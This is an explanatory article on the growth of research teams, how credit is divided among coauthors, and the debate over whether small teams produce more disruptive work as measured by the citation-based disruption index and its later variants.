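# Team Size, Collaboration and Individual Credit in Research

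## Why research moved to teams and what that did to credit

Collaboration in research means that two or more people produce a result together and publish it under all their names. It used to be the exception in most fields and is now the norm. Funders and research managers therefore have to decide how many people to put on a project. When a candidate's best paper has five names on it, a hiring committee has to decide how much of it to credit to the candidate.

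Evidence on both questions starts with the byline, the ordered list of authors on a paper. Nearly all research on the subject uses "team size" to mean the number of names in the byline.

### The growth of teams

Among 19.9 million articles in the Web of Science, a database of research articles and the citations between them, those in science and engineering averaged 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Team size rose in 170 of the 171 science and engineering subfields. Expensive equipment cannot be the whole reason, because teams also became more common in fields that need little of it. The share of papers written by teams rose from 17.5% in 1955 to 51.5% in 2000 in the social sciences, and from 19% to 57% in mathematics. In the arts and humanities, single authors still wrote over 90% of papers.

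Teams pulled ahead in citations too. A team's paper in science or engineering drew 1.7 times as many citations as a solo paper in 1955 and 2.1 times as many by 2000. (Citations measure attention. Whether small teams do more to disrupt a field, as Lingfei Wu and colleagues claimed in 2019, is a separate dispute.)

Research teams kept growing after 2000. Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025), in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, analysed 17 million journal articles from 2000 to 2024 and found that the number of authors per paper rose in all 23 fields they studied. In computer science, the average rose from 2.6 to 4.6. Medical papers now average more than six authors and mathematics papers fewer than three. Most astronomy papers had a single author up to 1960, but the average was about ten in 2025, according to *Demographics and growth of the astronomy and astrophysics community* (2026).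 Joint patents also became more common. Kim, Olmstead-Rumsey and Wang (2026), in *Ideas and Firm Dynamics*, report that the share of US patents with more than one inventor rose from below 50% in 1976 to above 80% in 2018. About 90% of those joint patents came from inventors at the same firm.

Solo authorship fell from about 49% of papers in the 1950s to about 13% in the 2010s, according to the counts in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026). The share of papers with ten or more authors rose from less than 0.1% to about 6%. The counts understate solo work somewhat, because Huang and Xie kept only papers with at least five references and at least one citation. In their wider data, 39% of solo papers had no citations, compared with 14.5% of papers with ten or more authors.

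### The burden of knowledge

The best-known explanation for the move to teams comes from the economist Benjamin Jones, in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2008). Researchers have to learn what others already know before adding to it, and this takes longer as knowledge accumulates. Jones points out that they can respond by studying for longer or by specializing more narrowly. Researchers who specialize more narrowly can solve fewer problems alone, so they need colleagues who know other parts of the field.

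In his model, the amount a person has to learn is b × D, where b is the breadth of their expertise and D is the depth of knowledge in their field. The cost of an education rises with that amount. If D doubles and people are willing to learn only as much as before, b has to halve.

Jones argues that people in deep fields don't study much longer than others, because people also choose their field. If drug research demanded many more years of study than toy design and paid no better over a lifetime, entrants would go elsewhere until incomes evened out. With incomes level, people in both fields choose about the same amount of education, so the deeper field has narrower specialists and bigger teams.

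Jones tested this on US patents granted between 1975 and 1999. Average team size rose from 1.73 inventors to 2.33. Inventors' age at their first invention rose by about 0.66 years per decade, and the chance that a solo inventor's next patent fell in a different technical class dropped by about 6% per decade. To compare fields, he measured depth by the size of a patent's citation tree, meaning the patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on. Patents with larger trees had larger teams, and among the deepest patents, a one-standard-deviation increase in tree size went with roughly one extra inventor. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors and patents for amusement devices 1.41. Yet the typical age at first invention was the same, 29, in 31 of 36 technical categories, as the model predicts.

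Jones controlled for the number of direct citations, since bigger teams might have larger trees just because they cite more, and the relationship became stronger. The age figures are less reliable because he could find birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors he searched for, and that quarter was not a random sample. His data also cover patents rather than papers, though a theory about the effort of learning should apply to both.

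Cheaper communication, larger grants and more research across disciplines probably also contributed, but none of these seems sufficient alone. Cunningham and colleagues compared five computing journals, some that attract work across disciplines and some that do not, and found that author counts had risen in all five since 1990.

### Whether AI tools are changing the trend

If the burden of knowledge pushed researchers into teams, a tool that reduces that burden might let some of them work outside teams again. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could be such a tool. A biologist who can get working statistical code from an LLM has less need for a statistician as a co-author.

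There is some evidence that the move toward larger teams may be reversing. *Return of the solo author* (2026) tracks the monthly share of single-author papers from January 2018 to December 2024 and fits separate trends before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The long decline in that share flattens or reverses at the release. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), papers that used AI had on average 1.33 fewer scientists than papers that did not, a difference of 19%. Most of the difference was in junior scientists, who averaged 1.99 per team on papers that used AI and 2.89 on the others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?*, also found smaller teams on papers whose text looked more AI-assisted, though the pattern was weaker in the Nature journals, and their detector can misclassify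 good professional editing as AI assistance.

However, *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) reports that average team size continued its long-term rise after 2022. These findings can both be true if more people publish alone while papers with many authors add even more. The rise in solo papers may also have occurred because fields where people often work alone started submitting a larger share of all papers, a possibility that *Recent Reversal in Single-Authored Papers* (2026) sets out to check.

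The division of work within teams may also be changing. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, found that after 2022 scientists published across more distant fields, while each contributor to a paper reported a narrower set of roles. Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, examined about 120,000 articles in the journal PLOS ONE and also found a more specialised division of labour after ChatGPT's release. Jones's theory fits only the first change, because people who can learn with less effort should work across more distant fields, as they seem to, but one would also expect them to do more of the jobs on each paper.

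All of these are before-and-after comparisons or correlations, and the pandemic disrupted laboratories and travel in the years just before ChatGPT. A manager planning a project today has little reason to assume that AI tools have made the specialists unnecessary.

### Very large author lists

Particle physics has the longest bylines. In 2015 the ATLAS and CMS collaborations, which run two detectors at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, published a joint measurement of the Higgs boson's mass with 5,154 authors. An equal split would give each about 0.02% of the paper. Such collaborations list every member who qualifies under their rules, including people who did not work on the particular analysis, on the grounds that nobody could have done it without the detector. In a 2001 article cited in Scientific American's *On Authorship Part I*, the information scientist Blaise Cronin called this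 "hyperauthorship" and asked in the title whether it was a perversion or a structural shift in how scholars communicate.

Papers with more than 20 authors are rare but becoming more common. In the six fields that *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026) covers, their share of all papers rose from 0.41% in 2010–2014 to 0.97% in 2023–2025. Physics and astronomy had the highest recent share, 3.80%.

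A few papers with very long author lists can distort the average team size. If 99 papers have four authors each and one has 3,000, the mean is 34, though no paper has close to that many authors. Cunningham and colleagues therefore used a mean that leaves out the most extreme 1%. The median, the team size of the middle paper, is also less affected by outliers and better describes a normal team. In the data behind *Curbing the Ramifications of Authorship Abuse in Science* (2025), the mean rose from four authors to about eight between 1991 and 2024, while the median rose from three to five.

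### What a byline count leaves out

Researchers measure team size by counting the names in bylines, because databases record bylines in the same form for tens of millions of papers and no comparable record exists of who did the work. Huang and Xie follow this common practice but do not claim that it is the only way to define collaboration. Zhang and colleagues call the people in a byline a "publication team", since the list may not include everyone on the project.

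The number of listed authors can be lower or higher than the number of people who earned credit. Ghost authorship means omitting somewho earned a place, such as an engineer who built the equipment or a statistician who ran the analysis. Gift authorship means listing someone who did not earn one, often a senior colleague. A five-author paper may be the work of two people with three advisers, or of five people and a dozen technicians. Findings about the best team size therefore describe the best number of listed authors, and a manager has to estimate how many staff that number represents.

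Cunningham and colleagues suspect that gift authorship accounts for part of the growth in teams. They credited each of a paper's n authors with 1/n of the paper and totaled each author's credit by year. Between 2000 and 2020 the average total fell by about 10%, even though the number of papers per author rose. They take the fall as a sign that some listed authors were adding little, because better software and communication should have made joint work easier over the same years.

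This is suggestive at most. The fractions for each paper sum to one, so the average is the number of papers divided by the number of people who published. Anything that makes a paper take more work will lower it. In astronomy that ratio has dropped from over two papers per author in the nineteenth century to 0.3 in 2025, and few people would attribute most of that drop to gift authorship. Jones's theory also predicts a fall, since narrow specialists get less done individually.

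### Credit shares and counterfactual contributions

When most papers had one author, credit rarely had to be divided. Now four coauthors can each list the same paper on their CVs, and a committee that counts papers will count it four times. To avoid this, the committee has to decide which of two easily confused quantities it wants to measure.

A person's credit share is the fraction of a joint result that someone assigns to them, and the shares of all contributors sum to one. A person's counterfactual contribution is how much worse or later the result would have been without them.

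Suppose only Ana can design a certain molecule and only Ben can make it, and together they produce a drug. Each has a counterfactual contribution equal to the whole drug, because it would not exist without that person's work. Their shares of the credit, whether half and half or 70 to 30, still have to add up to one drug. Now suppose either of them could have done everything alone, just as fast. Taking one away changes nothing, so both counterfactual contributions are zero, but their shares of the credit still add up to one drug.

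Jones gives a real example from Michael Malone's history of the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but they did not know how to turn their design into a working chip. Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did. On that account, Faggin's counterfactual contribution was enormous, whatever share of the credit he is given. If ten other engineers could have done the same job, he might deserve the same share, but his absence would have delayed the project by perhaps a few weeks.

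Whether to use shares or counterfactual contributions depends on the decision. Dividing prize money calls for shares, because the total is fixed. A funder deciding whether to pay Ben's salary needs to know what would happen without him, and his share of the byline is a poor guide to that. Counterfactual contributions, however, cannot safely be added up. If one foundation paid Ana and another paid Ben, each can truthfully claim that the drug would not exist without its grant, and a report that sums their claims will count the same drug twice.

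### Alignment research

Both decisions arise in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Much of it takes place at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These labs have large research staffs and direct access to their own models. Independent groups are researchers outside these labs who work alone, in a university, in a nonprofit such as Redwood Research, or in a mentoring programme such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. A funder in this field may have to choose between one team of ten and five pairs. A hiring committee may have to compare the lead author of a three-person paper with the twentieth author of a paper from a frontier lab.

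## How the disruption index works and what the 2019 study found

The disruption index, usually written D, is a score meant to show whether a paper replaced the work it built on, which a citation count does not show. For example, a new laboratory technique and a confirmation of an old theory might both collect 500 citations, but later researchers may cite the technique instead of earlier methods, and cite the confirmation together with the theory. The best-known claim about team size, that small teams disrupt and large teams develop, relies on this index.

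### Calculating D

Funk and Owen-Smith (2017) introduced the index for patents in *A Dynamic Network Measure of Technological Change*. Earlier researchers had divided major new technologies into those that destroyed the value of firms' existing skills and those that enhanced it. Funk and Owen-Smith thought the difference was a matter of degree, so they wanted a continuous score.

The same calculation works for papers. Start with the paper being scored, called the focal paper, and find every later paper that cites it or any of its references. Then count three groups:

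- F is the number of later papers that cite the focal paper and none of its references.
- B is the number that cite both the focal paper and at least one of its references.
- R is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the focal paper.

The index is D = (F − B) / (F + B + R).

Suppose F = 6, B = 4 and R = 10. Then D = (6 − 4) / (6 + 4 + 10) = 0.1, and the paper is slightly disruptive. D is 1 only if every later paper cites the focal paper but none of its references, and −1 only if every later paper cites the focal paper and at least one of its references. Papers with positive scores count as disruptive and those with negative scores as developing.

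Funk and Owen-Smith wrote the formula as an average, in which each later patent contributes 1, −1 or 0 depending on its group. With equal weights, this gives the same result. One of their high-scoring patents was Columbia University's, on inserting foreign genes into cells. It had nearly 340 citations by 2010, only one of them from a patent that also cited its predecessors. Another 14 patents cited the predecessors alone, so D was 0.95. Monsanto's patent on a herbicide-resistant soybean received 150 citations, all from patents that also cited its predecessors, and scored −0.85.

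Scores can change as citations accumulate. The patent on PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages, scored 0.16 five years after it was granted and 0.37 by 2010.

R cannot change the sign of D, but it can bring D close to zero. In the example above, if the references were famous and 1,980 later papers cited them without citing the focal paper, D would fall from 0.1 to about 0.001, even though nothing had changed in the ten papers that cite the focal paper. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, argue that growth in R is enough to explain why average scores have moved toward zero over the decades.

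At the other extreme, a work with no references scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because B and R must be zero. The patents on the scanning tunnelling microscope and on PCR, the standard method of copying DNA, covered important inventions, but they scored 1 because they listed no earlier patents.

### The assumption about citations

D is meaningful only if citations reflect the flow of knowledge. It assumes that researchers who cite the focal paper drew on it, and that they did not need any of its references they left out.

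There is a legal reason to believe that patent citations reflect which earlier work an invention drew on. US applicants have to list the earlier inventions relevant to theirs, and an examiner checks the list. Irrelevant entries make a patent harder to enforce, and missing ones can invalidate it. Researchers face no such penalties when they write papers. They may cite a colleague out of courtesy, or leave out a foundational result because everyone in the field knows it. Either habit changes D, even though the work that influenced the paper is the same.

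Even for patents, the relationship between team size and disruption depends on whose citations are counted. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017), an early draft of the 2019 study, compared citations supplied by applicants with those added by examiners for patents from 2009. Disruption fell with team size when measured with applicants' citations, but rose when measured with examiners'. Wu, Wang and Evans sensibly kept the applicants' citations, on the grounds that examiners point to competing technologies rather than to the ones an invention came from. Funk and Owen-Smith had found a tiny positive correlation (0.02) between D and the number of inventors in patents granted between 1977 and 2005, but most of those patents date from before the records showed who had added each citation.

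### The decline in disruption as teams grow

Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) applied D to papers, patents and software in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*. They collected more than 65 million works from 1954 to 2014: 42 million journal articles, 5 million US patents and 16 million projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They counted one software project as citing another if a core member had copied the other's code while working on it. They analysed D for only about 24.2 million articles, 2.5 million patents and 26,900 software projects.

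The 2019 study illustrates the index with two physics papers that had similar numbers of citations. A paper that introduced a model of self-organized criticality, in which systems such as sandpiles drift toward a tipping point by themselves, scored 0.86 because most later papers cited it without citing the earlier work it built on. A paper that reported producing a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter predicted in the 1920s, scored −0.58 because later papers that cited it nearly always cited the earlier work too.

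Disruption fell with each added team member in all three kinds of work. As teams grew from one member to 50, the average disruption percentile fell by 70 points for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software projects. The decline also appears as teams grow from one member to ten, a range that covers 98% of the papers.

The contrast is sharper among the most disruptive papers. About 8.6% of solo papers ranked in the top 5% for disruption, compared with 1.4% of papers with ten authors. But ten-person teams were 50% more likely than solo authors to reach the top 5% for citations. Disruption declined more steeply with team size among heavily cited papers than among the rest.

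### Percentiles and raw scores

Most of the published graphs show percentiles, which give a paper's rank among all papers. The differences in D itself are much smaller, because most papers score very close to zero. The averages Wu and colleagues report for several groups of papers show how much the two scales differ.

| Group of papers | Average D | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Nobel Prize-winning papers | 0.10 | 98th |
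| Original research that review articles cite | 0.0008 | 77th |
| Review articles | −0.0009 | 46th |
| Papers with government funding | −0.0024 | 31st |
| Papers that name an earlier author in the title | −0.0049 | 24th |

Review articles rank 31 percentiles below the research they review, but their D scores are only 0.0017 lower on a scale from −1 to 1. A score of zero falls at the 70th percentile, so most papers score slightly below zero, on the developing side of the scale.

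In the 2017 draft, each additional team member was associated with a drop of 0.00027 in raw D. If the slope is constant, a ten-person paper would score about 0.0024 lower than a solo paper. This difference is small: among 1,000 later papers that cite a focal paper or its references, D would rise by 0.002 if just one cited the focal paper alone instead of citing both.

Small-team papers tend to rank higher for disruption, but the typical paper, whether by three people or ten, does almost nothing to displace its predecessors. For a funder hoping for a rare breakthrough, the comparison of the top 5% is more relevant than the average. But even that group contains over a million papers, and few of them can have been breakthroughs.

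### Comparing papers by the same author

Disruption fell as teams grew even when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same author. They made this comparison because people who prefer small teams may also do more disruptive work. Their statistical method, called author fixed effects, removes the influence of stable differences between authors. The regression covered 96 million author-paper pairs and also controlled for publication year and broad topic.

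In the draft's smaller sample of researchers with Google Scholar profiles, D fell by 0.00027 with each added team member, but by only 0.00018 when papers were compared with others by the same author. Differences between scientists therefore accounted for about a third of the association, and the other two-thirds appeared when the same scientist worked in teams of different sizes.

Ten broad topics are a crude control for subject matter, so the published study also tried a finer one. Wu and colleagues trained a small neural network on titles and abstracts, then used it to represent the subject matter of 45,553 articles by 10,000 researchers along 100 dimensions. The results were very similar.

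These comparisons still don't account for the choice of project. The same epidemiologist might write a speculative essay alone and join 20 colleagues for a clinical trial. The essay could be more disruptive because of what it is about rather than because it has one author. In the draft, the authors acknowledge that their controls may miss detailed differences between projects.

Matching names to people also introduces error. When Wu and colleagues tested their matching against a registry of researcher IDs, its precision was 78%, so roughly a fifth of the matches were wrong. Some of the "same author" comparisons therefore involve two people with similar names.

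Wu and colleagues conclude that most of the difference "appears to emerge as a consequence of team size itself". The within-author result makes that more plausible, but because nobody assigned these researchers to teams at random, it does not show that splitting an existing team in half would make its work more disruptive.

### Fields and other controls

The pattern held in every period studied and in about 90% of disciplines. Disruption fell as team size grew in 86% of the 10,907 journals, each fitted with a separate trend. The consistent exceptions were engineering and computer science, where researchers publish many of their main results at conferences. The Web of Science data covered only journals, so the finding is a weaker guide to machine learning than to chemistry or medicine.

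Small teams might also look disruptive because they write more theory. Wu and colleagues split 4,258 papers into those with figures, a rough sign of empirical work, and those without. Disruption fell with team size in both groups. It still fell with team size when they removed citations between papers that shared an author, about 10% of all citations, and when they used four other versions of the index. *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025) lists thirteen such checks from the 2019 study. None of them accounts for the length of a paper's reference list, and much of the later dispute concerns that omission.

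### Nobel papers, reviews and expert opinion

Because a score built from citation patterns might not match what scientists mean by disruption, Wu and colleagues first tested it on 877 Nobel Prize-winning papers. These papers had an average score of 0.10, in the top 2% of papers from the same period. Disruptive papers by small teams were nearly three times as common among the Nobel papers as among other papers from the same journals and years.

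Important papers can have low scores. The Bose–Einstein paper, which scored −0.58, won a Nobel Prize. Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, calculated D for 511 Nobel papers and found that 107 (21%) had negative scores.

Review articles provided a second test. They summarize earlier research, so they should score lower than the articles they cite, and they did. Smaller teams also wrote the more disruptive reviews.

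The third test was a survey in which Wu and colleagues asked 20 scientists to name disruptive and developing papers in their own fields. The scientists made 190 suggestions. The disruptive papers had an average D of 0.215 and the developing papers −0.011. If you drew one paper from each list at random, the disruptive one would have the higher D about 83% of the time. The scientists had seen the two physics papers as examples before answering, which may have steered them toward the kind of contrast that D measures.

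The Nobel papers and the survey show that D can pick out extreme cases. Only the comparison with review articles tests D close to zero, where most papers lie, and it averages over thousands of articles, so it gives little reason to trust D for ranking two ordinary papers or two job candidates.

### Older sources and later recognition

Solo authors and small teams also cited older and less popular work than larger teams, which relied more on recent papers that were already well known. Among solo papers, 7.2% ranked in the top 5% for the age of their references, compared with 1.6% of ten-author papers.

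Wu and colleagues measured how well teams join distant ideas by looking for unusual combinations of journals in a paper's reference list. The frequency of these combinations rose slightly up to about ten authors, then fell sharply to below the level of a solo author, even though larger teams include more specialists.

Papers by small teams took longer to be recognized. Wu and colleagues measured this delay with the "Sleeping Beauty" index, which is high for papers that attract little notice for years and then get a burst of citations. Papers by one or two people ranked on average twice as high on the index as papers by ten-person teams. Large teams' papers were cited sooner, presumably because more people were already working on the same problems.

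Disruptive work was also riskier. Disruptive papers were more likely than developing papers to be among the least cited 10% over almost any period. Developing papers were more likely to be among the most cited 1% within 20 years of publication, but disruptive papers were more likely to be in that group after 30 years. A hiring committee that counts citations from the past five years will therefore tend to undervalue disruptive work, though much of what it overlooks will never be influential.

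Small and large teams also depend on each other. Wu and colleagues picked out 2,640 highly cited papers by teams of three or fewer that gained recognition late. Larger teams eventually cited these papers in 657,946 articles and accounted for a growing share of their citations over time.

### What the authors recommend

Wu and colleagues call both small and large teams essential and argue that science policy should support a range of team sizes. Lin and colleagues (2026), one of whom led the 2019 study, also describe development as "no less important than disruption".

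They also doubt that reserving money for small groups would be enough. Among 477,702 papers that acknowledged support from large government funders, those by small teams were no more disruptive than those by large ones. This may be because reviewers are cautious, because applicants write proposals to suit cautious reviewers, or because small teams feel bound to the plan they were funded for. We cannot tell from the data which explanation is right, and researchers who win grants may have differed from the rest to begin with.

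The paper recommends only that funders investigate the role of small teams. James Evans, the senior author, went further in the University of Chicago article *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, advising funders to act more like venture capitalists than big banks by backing many small, largely unconnected projects and expecting most to fail. The article also notes that some experiments, such as those at the Large Hadron Collider, need a single massive collaboration.

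The detection of gravitational waves is another example. Evans told The Conversation that it "could possibly have been the most conservative experiment in history", because it tested a century-old hypothesis by Einstein. The paper had more than 1,000 authors, and the discovery won the 2017 Nobel Prize in physics. Owen-Smith, who helped create the index, also argued in The Scientist for a mix of large teams that strengthen existing ideas and small teams that take risks. Neither he nor Wu and colleagues say what the right mix is.

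## Whether the small-team advantage survives re-analysis

Since 2019, several groups have repeated the comparison of small and large teams with different controls, different citation periods and new versions of the index. Small teams still score higher in most models that keep D, but by a margin too small to guide a funding decision. In October 2026, Huang and Xie replaced D with a variant and found that large teams score higher. Lingfei Wu, who led the 2019 study, replied with two colleagues the same month.

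Much of the dispute is about reference lists. Papers with many authors tend to cite more earlier work, and a longer list can lower D even if nothing else about the paper changes.

### How a longer reference list lowers D

In the example from the previous section, F was 6, B was 4 and R was 10, so D was 0.1.

Suppose the paper had listed another 15 references, with no other changes. Two of the six papers that seemed to cite it alone also cite one of the new references, so F falls to 4 and B rises to 6. Another 20 papers cite the new references but not the focal paper, so R rises to 30. Now D = (4 − 6) / (4 + 6 + 30) = −0.05. The paper has gone from slightly disruptive to slightly developing, although the same ten papers cite it for the same reasons.

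Huang and Xie looked for this pattern in 47 million papers. Average D drops steeply as reference lists get longer, turns negative at about 11 references, reaches its lowest point at about 30 and then stays close to zero. They also shuffled the citations so that each paper kept nearly the same number of references and citations but was linked to random papers. Shuffling should remove any real disruption, yet D still fell by 0.0141 between the shortest lists and its lowest point, compared with 0.0165 in the real network.

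So about 85% of the drop can be explained without any difference in disruption. Shuffling the network moves D toward zero but doesn't reproduce the switch from disruptive to developing. D never fell below zero in the shuffled network, because later papers hardly ever cite both a paper and one of its references by chance.

Whether this is a flaw in D depends on why a paper has a long reference list. A low score is accurate if a team cites 60 works because its result depends on all 60, but misleading if 12 authors have each added a few of their own papers. Both probably happen, and citation databases don't record why a work was cited.

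### Records with missing references

Some records lack a reference list, so a paper with such a record scores 1 if it is cited at all, however many works it actually references. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst, Algaba and colleagues argued that these records explain a different finding, the 2023 claim by Park, Leahey and Funk that science has become less disruptive. Missing lists are more common among older papers, so they raise the average score for earlier decades.

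Their critique appeared in *Nature* in August 2026 with a more cautious title. VUB (2026), the Brussels university where several of them work, gives it as "Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption". Park, Leahey and Funk replied the same day. According to the business school INSEAD, they re-ran the analysis with their critics' data and exclusions and found that the decline was still large and statistically significant.

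The same error could favour small teams, since older papers had fewer authors. Editorials and comments, which are not research papers, also often have very short reference lists. But the error cannot fully explain the small-team advantage, because Huang and Xie left out every paper with fewer than five references and still found that D fell as teams grew.

### Controlling for citation inflation

Reference lists have grown longer for decades. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020. With more papers and longer lists, the total number of citations grows by about 5% a year. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, return to their earlier claim that this growth pushes D toward zero. Teams have also grown over time, so larger teams will appear to be associated with lower D unless the analysis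 separates the effect of team size from that of citation growth.

They first tested the idea in a simulated citation network. As reference lists lengthened, D fell about as much as it has in real data. In a second run, they stopped the lists from growing after 107 of the 150 periods but changed nothing else, and D began to rise.

Their next test used real papers from the journal *PNAS*, which in 2011 began offering authors a longer, online-only format called PNAS Plus. Editors and reviewers treated both formats alike, and the two sets of articles had similar citation counts and team sizes, but the PNAS Plus articles averaged 57 references and the others 41. Among 18,644 articles, those in PNAS Plus had scores slightly closer to zero, and the difference in reference counts accounted for the entire gap. Petersen and colleagues ignored the sign of D in this test, so it supports only the claim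 that longer reference lists bring scores closer to zero and can't show whether they turn disruptive papers into developing ones.

To study team size, they analysed 7.8 million articles published between 1995 and 2015 in the 1,000 journals with the most papers. They compared each article's D with that of others from the same journal and year, and controlled for how many references and citations it had. With these controls, D rose slightly as teams grew from three authors to 25. The difference between a two-author paper and a 25-author paper was 0.09 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average). They call that difference noise and consider it too small to matter for policy.

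The peer-reviewed version, Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), appeared in the *Journal of Informetrics*. Its model, unlike the 2019 study's, did not compare papers by the same author, so differences between authors may affect the estimate.

### Late recognition and the citation window

Petersen and colleagues counted only the citations that papers received in their first five years. In a reply in the same journal, Lin and colleagues (2025) argued that five years is too short to judge small teams, whose papers often take years to attract notice.

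They ran the same model on papers published in six different years, counting citations up to 2020, for windows of 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 25 years. With five years of citations, they got the same positive slope as Petersen and colleagues. The slope changed sign at about ten years and was negative for the longer windows. Papers from 1995 and 2015 differ in more than the time they have had to collect citations, so they also scored 676,831 papers from 2005 twice, once with a five-year window and once with a much longer one, and the slope changed sign there too.

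This explanation is reasonable, but the length of the window does not always change the result. When Huang and Xie calculated D without controlling for references or citations, it fell with team size over every window, including one of only two years. So in these studies, a short window produces a positive slope only when combined with controls like those that Petersen and colleagues used.

### Running hundreds of models

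The models in those two papers are both defensible but give opposite results. Leibel and Bornmann (2026), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, tried to find out which analytical choices explain the difference. In a multiverse analysis, researchers run every reasonable combination of choices instead of picking one model and a few checks.

The preprint covers 320 models, which combine five versions of D, four citation windows, and four yes-or-no choices: whether to control for citation counts, control for reference counts, drop outliers, and compare papers by the same author. The versions of D differ in how many of the focal paper's references a later paper must cite to count toward B. The standard index requires one, and the strictest requires five, so that a passing mention of a single reference has no effect.

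Leibel and Bornmann's sample was 108,322 papers from 2000 to 2005, about four-fifths of them in biology or medicine. They kept only papers whose references were all in the database, which avoids the problem of missing reference lists but excludes most papers.

The re-analysis reproduced both of the earlier results on this one sample. Each model's coefficient is the difference in disruption score, in standard deviations, associated with one additional author. It was −0.024 in the 2019 model and 0.006 in the model from Petersen and colleagues. Of the 320 models, 222 gave a negative and statistically significant coefficient, 38 gave a positive and significant one, and 60 gave one that was not significant.

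Comparing papers by the same author lowered the coefficient by 0.0075 on average, which favours small teams. Controlling for citation counts raised it by 0.0049, and using the strictest version of D instead of the standard one raised it by 0.0077. Controlling for reference counts raised it by only 0.0013. This suggests that reference lists don't explain most of the small-team advantage, although the sample left out papers with fewer than ten references, where D is most sensitive to the length of the list.

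Leibel and Bornmann then discarded the models they considered hard to defend, keeping only those that compared papers by the same author, controlled for citation counts and used a window of at least ten years. Of the 60 that remained, 58 had a significant negative coefficient and none had a significant positive one.

They could not decide whether to control for reference counts, so they kept models with and without the control. The physicist Jorge Hirsch cited only six works in the paper that introduced the h-index, a widely used measure of a researcher's output, and that paper started a new line of research. If new ideas have few predecessors to cite, a short reference list is part of what makes a paper disruptive, and controlling for its length would hide some of the effect they wanted to measure. But if lists are long for unrelated reasons, omitting the control lets citation inflation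 bias the results.

Their results do not support the citation-window explanation. If late recognition were hiding an advantage for small teams, longer windows should have lowered the coefficient. Across all 320 models, however, moving from a five-year to a ten-year window raised the average coefficient by 0.0005, and counting every citation up to 2023 raised it by 0.0017. The average could mask the effect in some models. In the stricter set, the most negative estimate came from the longest window and the estimate closest to zero came from a ten-year window, but those two models also used different versions of D.

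The effects are very small even in the stricter set. The average coefficient was −0.0091, or roughly 0.0001 on the scale of D. Going from two authors to seven would lower the expected score by about 5% of a standard deviation, and by 8% in the most extreme model. By comparison, an author at the 90th percentile for disruption scored 30% of a standard deviation higher than the median author. A funder who trusts D would therefore gain more from choosing the right people than from limiting the number of authors.

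The peer-reviewed version, published in *Quantitative Science Studies* in March 2026, has 180 models in its final set, up from 60 in the preprint, so the preprint's exact counts may not match it. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2026), LMU Munich's summary of the published article, reports the same conclusion, that small teams score higher on average but the difference is too small to justify far-reaching policy recommendations.

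### Making reference lists equal

The two papers from October 2026 are preprints that have not yet passed peer review. In the first, Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from multi-author papers until every team-size group had the same distribution of reference-list lengths as solo papers. Then they recalculated D.

D fell with team size over every citation window from two to 30 years when the full lists were used, but rose over all of those windows with the shortened lists. The main version of the test covers papers published before 1990, and later papers gave similar results.

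This is good evidence that the sign of the team-size effect is fragile. But deleting references only from papers with several authors gives those papers an advantage. A solo paper with 20 references keeps all of them, while a ten-author paper with 40 might lose half, including the one predecessor that most later papers cite alongside it. Those later papers then move from B to F, which raises the score. A list of 40 cut to 20 at random also differs from a list of 20 that the authors chose. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deletion changes which predecessors remain as well as how many, and do not claim the test measures the causal effect of reference counts.

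The link between team size and reference-list length is also less regular than their argument suggests. In the 2000s, solo papers averaged 32.9 references, four-author papers 27.9, and papers with ten or more authors 34.8. In the 1970s and 1980s, solo papers had the longest lists on average. Most papers in the main test come from those two decades, so average length cannot explain why larger teams scored lower there. The spread of lengths might still explain it, because many solo papers have very short lists, and those papers have the highest D.

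### The one-reference disruption index

Huang and Xie also propose a replacement for D, the one-reference disruption index, or 1D. Lin, Yang and Wu write it oneD in their reply. It scores a paper against one reference at a time, as if that were the only work it cited, and averages the results. For a reference r, the score is

d(r) = (F − B) / (F + B + R),

where F is the number of later papers that cite the focal paper but not r, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only r. If the paper has n references, 1D is the sum of the n scores divided by n. Adding a reference adds one more score to the average, so it no longer enlarges a single pool of later papers.

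Suppose ten later papers cite a focal paper that has two references. Eight of the ten also cite the first reference, which is famous, and two other papers cite it without citing the focal paper. Its score is (2 − 8) / (2 + 8 + 2) = −0.5. Only one of the ten cites the second reference, which is obscure. That paper also cites the famous reference, and nobody else cites the obscure one. The obscure reference's score is (9 − 1) / (9 + 1 + 0) = 0.8. The average of the two scores is 0.15, so the paper counts as disruptive under 1D, while its D is −0.5.

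With eight more references like the obscure one, 1D would rise to 0.67 while D would stay at −0.5. This rise is a problem for 1D if the paper mainly builds on the famous reference.

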